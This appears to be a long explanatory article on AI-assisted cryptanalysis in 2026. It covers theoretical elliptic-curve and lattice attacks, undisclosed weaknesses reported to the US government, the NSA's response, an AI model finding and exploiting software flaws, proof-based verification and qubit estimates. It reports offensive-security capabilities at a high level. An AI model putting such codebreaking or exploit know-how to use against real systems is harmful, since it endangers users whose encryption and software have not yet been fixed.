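P-256, a widely used curve, has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so the attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, a public contest on curves of increasing size, lists the same figure for Bitcoin's curve and 2¹⁹² for the larger P-384.

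At the end of October, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and others in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm that is based on the ETH refutation and needs no quantum computer. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives its expected running time for a b-bit curve as 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)). The algorithm makes random choices, as does a similar one by Kaarelson that uses Anthropic's counting method instead of OpenAI's. On 24 November, Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren added a deterministic version, which assumes OpenAI's construction.

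Satoru Kanno (菅野, 2026), chief technology officer of GMO Connect, applied the November paper's method to P-256 and found that a single step, which tries combinations one by one, already takes much more work than Pollard's rho method. Neither the Bochum paper nor the November one gives the total work needed for P-256, or shows that the new method takes less work than Pollard's rho at any size in practical use. People on social media nevertheless announced that elliptic-curve signatures were broken.

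The formula suggests why. Using logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, a 256-bit curve gives log b = 8, and the fourth root of 8 is about 1.68. Dividing 256 by 1.68 gives 152, so the attack would take 2¹⁵² steps, about 17 million times as many as Pollard's rho. The attack beats rho only if the fourth root of log b is more than 2, so the key has to be longer than 65,536 bits. If the constant is 2, the key has to be longer than 2²⁵⁶ bits.

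Kanno adds that this doesn't prove the approach will always be slow. A different way of counting might be faster, but nobody has yet published an estimate of how much faster.

### Lattices with and without extra structure

科学なるほど新聞's *格子暗号* (2026), a Japanese science glossary, gives a small example of learning with errors, the problem made of slightly wrong equations. The secret numbers are a = 2 and b = 3, and the attacker sees these equations:

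- 2a + 3b = 14
- a + 4b = 13
- 3a + b = 9
- 5a + 2b = 15

The correct totals are 13, 14, 9 and 16. An attacker who solves the first two equations as if they were exact gets a = 3.4 and b = 2.4, which is wrong.

In the unstructured version of the problem, all the numbers in front of the unknowns are random, so a public key has to contain or generate a very large table of them. A structured lattice saves space by building many equations from one. Each new equation takes the numbers from the previous one, moves the last number to the front and changes its sign, so 5, 2, 7, 1 becomes −1, 5, 2, 7 and then −7, −1, 5, 2. ML-KEM uses blocks of 256 numbers, so 256 random numbers replace 65,536. The secret has k blocks, where k is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level.

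The ETH refutation also led to an attack on structured lattices, which relies on the refutation's main theorem. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), dated 21 November, describes the attack. Its title page gives the author as ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart". In the basic version, every secret number is 0 or 1, and each error is equally likely to be any value in a known range of W values. The running time is 2^O(mnr/√log(mnr)), where n is the block size, m is the number of samples (blocks of equations), and r is the number of binary digits the attack keeps from each equation. This is subexponential only if the range of errors grows very slowly as the blocks get larger.

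For a block of 256 numbers, with one sample and five possible errors, r is 5 and mnr is 1,280. With a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 1,280 divided by 3.2, or about 400. But the secret has only 256 bits, so trying every possibility takes 2²⁵⁶ steps. The attack would need a block of more than 6.7 million numbers to be faster than trying every possible secret. According to Smart's paper, "astronomical solver cutoffs" rule out giving a concrete size at which the attack becomes worthwhile.

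Unstructured lattices also have a slightly subexponential attack, which is older than the ETH refutation. In September, Hu, Han and Gao (2026) proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* that certain versions of learning with errors can be solved in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, with an unstated constant in the exponent. The ln ln n term grows very slowly, reaching only about 3 when n is a billion. The proof doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, because it requires all the numbers in the equations to be independent.

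### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

Anthropic's papers of 30 November contain a much larger asymptotic advance. Unreleased Claude models produced the research, and Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Rumours of a break in widely used encryption had been spreading for days before the papers came out. (The elliptic-curve finding that the US National Security Agency announced soon afterward is a separate matter, as Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out.)

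The main result is a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, including versions of the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For blocks of size n and a secret of k blocks, the algorithm takes n^(poly(k) × log n) steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. When k is fixed, the number of steps grows quasipolynomially in n, far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

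Earlier claims of fast quantum algorithms for lattices had turned out to be wrong. Yilei Chen announced one in April 2024, and other researchers found a fatal error within eight days. Bernstein (2026) reported in August a computer-checked proof that another proposed algorithm, for a problem closely tied to lattices, takes exponential time. Anthropic's result has held up better so far. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, reported no error in it. The group used AI models to make the attack as efficient as it could before estimating the attack's cost.

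CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones at the sizes used in the standards. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic's own paper also states that the attack is impractical for ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

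The formula n^(log n) leaves out everything that multiplies log n in the exponent, including the polynomial in k. For n = 256, log n is 8, so without a multiplier the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich attacker could manage on ordinary computers. A multiplier of 2 raises this to 2¹²⁸ steps, and a multiplier of 16 raises it to 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG's estimate therefore implies a multiplier of at least about 16, even for the smallest version of ML-KEM.

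The next table shows what would happen if the multiplier were exactly 16 and designers increased the block size while keeping k at 2. It assumes that the old attack takes 2¹⁴³ operations, the minimum for NIST's lowest security category, when n = 256, and that the exponent doubles each time n doubles.

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 512 | 2²⁸⁶ | 2¹²⁹⁶ |
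| 1,024 | 2⁵⁷² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹⁴⁴ | 2¹⁹³⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2²²⁸⁸ | 2³⁰⁴ × 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁵⁷⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

On these made-up but generous assumptions, the new attack outperforms the old one only when the blocks are 32 times as large as in the standards, and both attacks are already impractical at much smaller sizes.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises k but leaves n at 256, so the new attack gains no asymptotic advantage. Suppose the polynomial were k⁴, which gives the multiplier of 16 when k is 2. With k = 4, the multiplier would be 256 and the attack would take 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ steps, whereas the exponent for the older attacks only roughly doubles. If the polynomial grows faster than k itself, the new attack falls further behind the older ones at each higher level.

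To threaten the smallest version of ML-KEM, someone would have to lower the multiplier from 16 or more to about 2, which would reduce the work by a factor of nearly 2⁹⁰⁰. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will ever make the attack take less work at the sizes used in practice. Ryan adds that the result also depends heavily on other details of a scheme, such as the size of its errors. He recommends that people who use these standards do nothing for now, while cryptographers reassess how strong the keys are.

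Anthropic also reported that its models found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Three further papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence that unstructured codes are secure. The models' failure is probably better evidence than a similar failure by a few human specialists, since the same models did find something new about structured lattices. How much better depends on how much effort went into the search, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish the effort they put into attacking each system as well as the result. Anthropic now has somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but Otto quotes the company as still ranking them among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

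### When theory becomes practice

Nobody seems to have counted how often asymptotic attacks later become practical, but both outcomes have happened with problems similar to these.

The most worrying precedent involves discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic. These are number systems in which, for example, adding any number to itself gives zero, and some proposed codes relied on them. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2018) write in *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic* that progress had nearly stalled for almost thirty years before a series of striking advances. In 2013, other researchers found a quasipolynomial algorithm. Early estimates suggested that it would not affect one code with 128 bits of security and would reduce another to about 95 bits. In early 2014, less than a year after those estimates, Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel found a better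 way to represent the numbers, which cut the first code's security to about 59 bits and let them break the second completely.

Elliptic curves provide the opposite case. In 2004 Igor Semaev proposed attacking them by turning the underlying problem into systems of polynomial equations. Pierrick Gaudry and Claus Diem developed his idea into algorithms that beat Pollard's rho in theory for curves over certain structured number systems, and Diem showed that some of these cases are subexponential. But the running time includes a hidden factor that grows roughly as 2^(n²), where n measures how much structure the number system has. At n = 10 that factor is about 2¹⁰⁰. Later papers suggested similar methods might work on other curves, but none led to a practical attack on a standard curve.

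The new lattice algorithm resembles both cases. Like the 2013 algorithm, it is quasipolynomial and exploits extra structure. But researchers used the 2013 methods to set computing records almost immediately on ordinary machines, while the new algorithm currently needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer that nobody has built. A sharp fall in CIRG's estimate, or a successful attack on a small test version, would be an early sign that it was developing as the 2013 methods did. AI could also bring improvements sooner, since Majdoddin took only four days to improve the 3-SAT figures with Claude's help.

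## The weaknesses reported to the US government in 2026

AI companies published the impractical attacks in the autumn of 2026. They also found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet today, which they reported to the US government but did not publish. In December the government warned the public without naming the codes.

### From private reports to a public warning

Most of what is known about the months before December came out later, from unnamed sources. VandeHei dates the first private conversations to the summer. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects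 the government's own.

The administration then asked the companies to pause. Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources.

By late November there were rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, or that Anthropic had broken RSA. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published its quantum algorithm for structured lattices, and many people assumed the rumours had been about this.

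Two days later the NSA issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks. The agencies said that "American SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI of every kind, so the agencies were not announcing that anyone had built superintelligence. After consulting the companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

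On the same day, the NSA sent a more urgent notice to the people who run and supply national security systems, the networks that carry classified and other sensitive government information. It told them to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*).

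The two documents can both be right, though they seem to disagree. The joint statement only rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It is consistent with an attack so expensive that only a few governments could use it, and only on a few keys, or with one that is likely to become cheap in five years. The NSA's notice also takes into account the danger from quantum computers, and its readers have secrets that must be kept for decades. The NSA warned them that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later.

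Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the agency had not named the companies or the algorithms, or made clear whether the disclosures went beyond what was already public. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning was "quite rare". Within hours, eight large technology companies had backed the government's advice, including Cloudflare. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that researchers had given the industry time to act before any technique became public, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026).

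On Thursday 3 December, the Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than the lattice papers, had prompted the warning. The New York Times reported the same day that the NSA had asked both companies, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) also reports, in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, that RSA-2048 had not been broken. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

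Investors had little information. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their models had found the weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official's assurance that "bank accounts are not being drained".

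On 6 December Reuters added Google to the list of companies that had paused, and VandeHei reported that the companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power. He could not tell whether all of them had complied with the request. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, the New York Times identified the weak code on 7 December as a form of elliptic-curve cryptography.

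The NSA did not answer Reuters, but it told the Times that it was not "slowing down advances in technology" and was collaborating with the labs on defence and research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes the agency as pushing back on the reports of a pause. But its statement to the Times does not amount to a denial, because an agency could ask companies to stop one kind of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology.

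### What is known about the weaknesses

The next table separates what officials and companies have said publicly from what newspapers have reported citing unnamed sources. Much of the middle column comes from the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI.

| Question | Stated openly | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models | Anthropic knew of one by October, and OpenAI replicated it in November |
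| Which codes do they affect? | Some that protect the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | A "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography |
| What would an attack cost? | No figure; no immediate threat to the public | No figure, but it would not need a quantum computer |
| How would it work? | The flaw is in the underlying mathematics and has always existed | Nothing |

There is good evidence that the warning has a real basis. Two competing companies and several agencies vouch for it, as does Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the discovery new and valid, though he too saw no immediate threat. But there is no public independent review of it, as there was of the lattice attack, which CIRG assessed.

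"Weaker version" could refer to shorter keys or to curves with some special property. The NSA's technical guidance may contain a clue. In it, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve, including some common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The 256-bit curves fit this description, because the NSA has approved only the larger P-384 for national security systems since 2015. However, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken or weakened. The 256-bit curves would have been on such a list even if AI had found nothing wrong with them.

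Wang asks whether AI has rediscovered an attack the NSA has known about since 2015. In August of that year, the agency surprised cryptographers by advising anyone who had not yet moved to elliptic curves to save their money and wait for post-quantum codes, giving quantum computers as the reason. Some people suspected that it had secretly found a better attack, but no evidence of one emerged. Whitehouse's word "new" counts slightly against Wang's idea, although an official at an intelligence agency might not know about an older attack or be free to disclose it.

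Without a figure for the cost, it is impossible to judge how bad the weakness is. Suppose a new attack on a 256-bit curve took fewer than the usual 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker had a billion machines that each carried out a billion steps a second. Recovering one key would take:

- about 40,000 years if the attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps
- 39 years if it took 2⁹⁰
- two weeks if it took 2⁸⁰
- 18 seconds if it took 2⁶⁴.

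A responsible company would report any of these to the government. The first would be harmless until somebody improved it, but the last would be an emergency. The official assurances make the last very unlikely but are compatible with the other three.

VandeHei's phrase "enough compute" is also ambiguous. The companies may already have an attack that works but takes too much computing power for them to run, in which case someone with more machines could run it. Or they may mean that they could find an attack by giving more computing power to the AI agents searching for one, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. That would be a forecast, and the search might fail. The word "plausibly" fits the second reading slightly better, since a company with a working attack would know roughly how much computing power it needs.

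### Reasons to withhold an attack

Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and publishes the details once there is a fix, often after about 90 days. This is harder with a flaw in the mathematics of a code, because no single company can fix it. Everyone who uses the code has to replace it, which can take years. If the details came out first, governments and criminals could use them against anyone who hadn't switched. Publishing the attack on HAWK didn't carry this risk because nobody was using HAWK.

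The risk of theft is a reason to go further and stop the research itself. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Even if a company finds an attack and doesn't publish it, spies could steal it from the company's servers, and AI companies are largely responsible for their own security.

Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules that would make such restrictions permanent. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking research a "huge national security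 issue" and said the government should decide who sees what, and when.

The US government has tried to control cryptographic research before. In 1981 a panel of academics, set up at the NSA's request, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publishing them. In the 1990s the government tried to limit the use and export of strong encryption programs, but eventually gave up. Reuters describes a clearance requirement as the strictest restriction since then, and notes that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

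### Reasons to keep looking

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the case for withholding attacks while defenders prepare. But she rejects the case for stopping the search. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a code has to come from its ability to withstand rigorous attack. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.)

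Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their joint statement and agree that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also announce new safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used codes. These positions are hard to reconcile in practice, because an academic who tests a code to strengthen it asks a model for much the same help as an attacker does. Safeguards had already kept Fluri and colleagues from including two of the strongest models in their benchmark of AI codebreaking.

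A clearance rule would shut out even more of the people who test codes. Two Belgians designed AES, a professor in Leiden helped design HAWK, and a group in Bochum posted the first subexponential algorithm for ordinary elliptic curves. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source in the same story said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause had already used up about two-thirds of the lead. That lead is only a rough guide to how long a monopoly might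 last, because a company can be 90 days behind in general ability and much further behind in codebreaking, or not behind at all.

Other results from 2026 suggest that rediscovery is quick. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within hours of each other, and four academic cryptographers submitted an attack closely related to Claude's AES attack a day after Claude's came out. Groups with similar tools working on the same problems tend to find the same things at about the same time.

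The elliptic-curve case may be weaker evidence of this than it seems. The companies wrote that they had found weaknesses "separately", but the New York Times' sources said that OpenAI had replicated Anthropic's finding. If OpenAI's researchers had heard that there was a weakness to find, their task would have been much easier. Even a false hint that someone had solved the Keccak challenge was enough to restart a model that had stopped working on it.

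The December warning gave everyone a hint of this kind, and this time it was true. Rival labs now know that AI can find a flaw in a code in current use, and they know roughly where to look from press reports. The government could hardly have avoided giving the hint, because people won't replace a code they believe to be sound. But hiding the method will now delay rivals for less time than if nobody had known it existed. Defenders should probably plan for the method to stay secret for only months.

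### A secret held by a few people

If the secret lasts, only a small group will know which of the world's codes are weak. That group includes some employees of a few AI companies, American and British officials, and at least one of the technology firms that backed the warning. A small bank, or the government of a country that nobody briefed, knows only that it should upgrade. The bitcoin crash shows how much money someone with inside knowledge might have made, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

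The NSA's role is awkward because it both defends American codes and breaks foreign ones. Under the proposed rules, it would be the first to learn of a flaw it could use to read other countries' messages, and it would have a say in when those countries found out. VandeHei compares the agency's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and it's not clear why it keeps this quiet. He still considers the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

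AI Frontiers had predicted that intelligence agencies would keep a discovery like this to themselves. The NSA instead went public within a few months, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. It may have had little choice, because at least two companies knew about the weaknesses and wanted to protect their own systems.

The agency kept a comparable secret for much longer in the twentieth century. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became DES, the US encryption standard before AES. By 1974 IBM's researchers had discovered differential cryptanalysis (tracking small differences between messages), which the NSA already knew about. IBM chose the cipher's substitution tables to resist the method and, after discussions with the agency, kept the reason secret. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in 1994 that publishing the design principles would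 have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it around 1990. They were surprised to find that DES resisted it well. Their best attack needed about 2⁴⁷ messages of the attacker's choosing, far too many to collect in practice. Small changes to the tables would have made the cipher much weaker, so the choice of tables had been protecting users without their knowledge. But the method quickly broke FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese company introduced in the late 1980s.

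The secrecy also damaged trust. Outside experts could see that someone had chosen the tables carefully, but nobody would explain how, and some suspected a back door. They were wrong about DES, but in 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator, Dual EC, that the NSA had promoted and that contained unexplained constants. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had built a back door into it, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

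Unexplained advice from the NSA has therefore turned out well in some cases and badly in others. The advice of December 2026 is easier to trust, because it recommends codes that came out of a public competition and because companies that have seen the evidence are following it themselves. Secrecy is also less useful than it was with DES. IBM and the NSA could quietly strengthen DES before anyone used it, but elliptic curves are already in billions of devices, and nobody can replace them without telling the owners that something is wrong.

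## Software flaws, stolen keys and quantum computers

Most attackers never try to defeat the mathematics of a code, because they can usually get the same data more easily another way. Schneier explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that the mathematics strongly favours the defender, who can always use a longer key. Software, hardware, networks and users don't give the defender that advantage, and an attacker needs a weakness in only one of them.

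### Ways around the mathematics

Programmers can make mistakes when they turn a sound encryption method into a program. Between 2006 and 2008, an editing error left the OpenSSL library on Debian Linux with almost no randomness for making keys. It could produce only 32,768 different keys of each type and size on a given kind of computer. An RSA-2048 key from one of these machines looked normal, and its public number was as hard to factor as any other. But the key had 15 bits of security instead of 112, because it was one of only 2¹⁵ (32,768) possible keys.

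An attacker who gets into a device can copy the keys on it. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to get into email accounts, including some at the US State Department. A US government review the following year found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

A device can also leak a key while using it. In the small RSA example, Alice decrypts Bob's number by squaring repeatedly, with an extra multiplication for each 1 in the binary form of her private key, 10111, so the time and power her computer uses depend on the key. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that such timing differences can reveal a whole key. Programmers now try to write cryptographic code that takes the same steps whatever the key is. This is hard because compilers and chips rearrange the work to save time.

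Some attackers get around the encryption instead of breaking it. A message has to be readable on the sender's and recipient's phones, so spyware on either one can copy it. People also expose messages by mistake. In March 2025, a senior US official accidentally added a journalist to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, where officials then discussed air strikes on Yemen. The journalist could read their messages even though, as far as anyone knows, Signal's encryption worked as intended.

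### What Claude Mythos Preview found

AI has made programming errors much easier to find and exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks on them. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Mythos Preview also found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared collections of code that programs use for encryption. Anthropic attributes these to programmers' mistakes, not to the encryption methods themselves. In June 2026 Schneier wrote that AI was changing computer security but not advancing cryptography, though the attack on HAWK came out eight weeks later.

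Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Finding and exploiting software flaws used to take rare expertise, and Anthropic said AI had dramatically lowered the skill and cost required. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic therefore gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before other models became as capable.

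Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools did, but they warn that the transition may be rough. They also say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. Its abilities came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies can expect the same abilities as their own models improve. Anthropic has since widened access, announcing in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the model's successor was available in one of its security products. It also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

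Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored similarly on many tests, and its release had not caused a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics had relied partly on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, and on tests where both models already scored close to the maximum. Carlini and colleagues tested models on old flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Our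 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of the model, so part of the increase may just reflect more searching. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI suspects that the main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which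 save human time.

Defenders are short of human time above all. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to developers, some without an outside review, and knew of fixes for only 629, or about one in eight. Anyone with a similar model may be able to find some of the flaws that remain unfixed.

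The published part of Anthropic's list includes flaws in six well-known cryptographic libraries: OpenSSL, wolfSSL, Botan, libgcrypt, libssh2 and NSS. One in wolfSSL, rated critical, could have let an attacker forge certificates for any website. That is as useful to an impostor as breaking the signature scheme itself, but it works only against programs that use wolfSSL, and a software update can fix it. One of the libgcrypt flaws was in its code for ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. Switching to new algorithms protects against mathematical advances that could break the old ones, but it also means running software that has had less testing.

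In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments.

### Proofs that a program cannot crash

Fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Developers often test a library with a fuzzer, which feeds it millions of random inputs to see whether any cause a crash. A library that passes can still crash on an input that wasn't tested. A formal proof can cover every input, but according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source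 libraries.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Claude turned the existing tests into theorems about the compiled programs and fixed bugs it found along the way. The work took a few weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could establish this. The kernel of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

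Within these limits the guarantee holds against any attacker, however intelligent, just as Shannon's proof does for the one-time pad. But the limits matter:

- The theorems don't show that a library does its job. A program that "encrypted" every message by returning it unchanged would never crash.
- They cover particular test programs, which run one thread at a time, and not every way of using the library.
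- They describe a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and servers use x86 chips, and phones use Arm.
- They don't rule out leaks through timing or power use, and they can't stop anyone from stealing a key.

Other groups are working on some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security firms believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on an x86 chip. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) goes beyond ruling out crashes and proves that cryptographic code gives the right answers. Its tools translate the code into Lean, and AI models then prove that the translation matches a mathematical definition of what the code should compute.

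Even a correct proof depends on assumptions it doesn't prove. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a bug in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every Lean program needs. The proof didn't cover the runtime. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model of the system and deciding what to prove about it. An attacker who can't find a flaw in what has been proved will probably look for one in whatever the model leaves out.

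### How many qubits an attack needs

A perfect program would still be vulnerable to a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm. The main obstacle to building one is that qubits, the quantum version of bits, make frequent errors.

An ordinary computer can protect a 1 by storing it as 111. If one copy flips and leaves 101, a majority vote restores the right value. A quantum computer can't copy an unknown state, and reading a qubit disturbs it. Engineers instead spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly check whether certain groups of them still agree, without reading the logical qubit's value. The standard method, the surface code, needs a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits for each logical one.

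The next table gives recent estimates of how many physical qubits an attack would need. Most of the figures come from *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (Chua, 2026). The rest come from *Could 30,000 Qubits Put Exposed Bitcoin Keys at Risk?* (Thompson, 2026), *Alice & Bob* (Ivezic, 2026) and the quantum computing company IonQ.

| Target | Proposed machine | Qubits | Time |
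|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Google, superconducting circuits | 500,000 | 18 minutes |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Alice & Bob, "cat" qubits | about 30,000 | about an hour |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Oratomic, single atoms | 26,000 | 10 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | IonQ, trapped ions | 20,000 | under 26 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Oratomic, single atoms | 10,000 | 3 years |
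| RSA-2048 | Oratomic, single atoms | 100,000 | 97 days |
| RSA-2048 | Alice & Bob, "cat" qubits | 22,593 | 3 days |
| RSA-2048 | Oratomic, single atoms | 10,000 | 120 years |

256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography is harder for ordinary computers to break than RSA-2048, but it is usually easier for a quantum computer because Shor's algorithm works with much shorter numbers.

Several years ago, estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 were in the tens of millions. Chua reports that they fell to a million by 2025, 100,000 by February 2026, and 10,000 soon afterward. Part of the fall comes from allowing the computation to run longer. A well-known 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits running for eight hours. Oratomic's 100,000-qubit machine would need 200 times fewer qubits but take about 290 times as long, partly because atoms are slower to operate than superconducting circuits.

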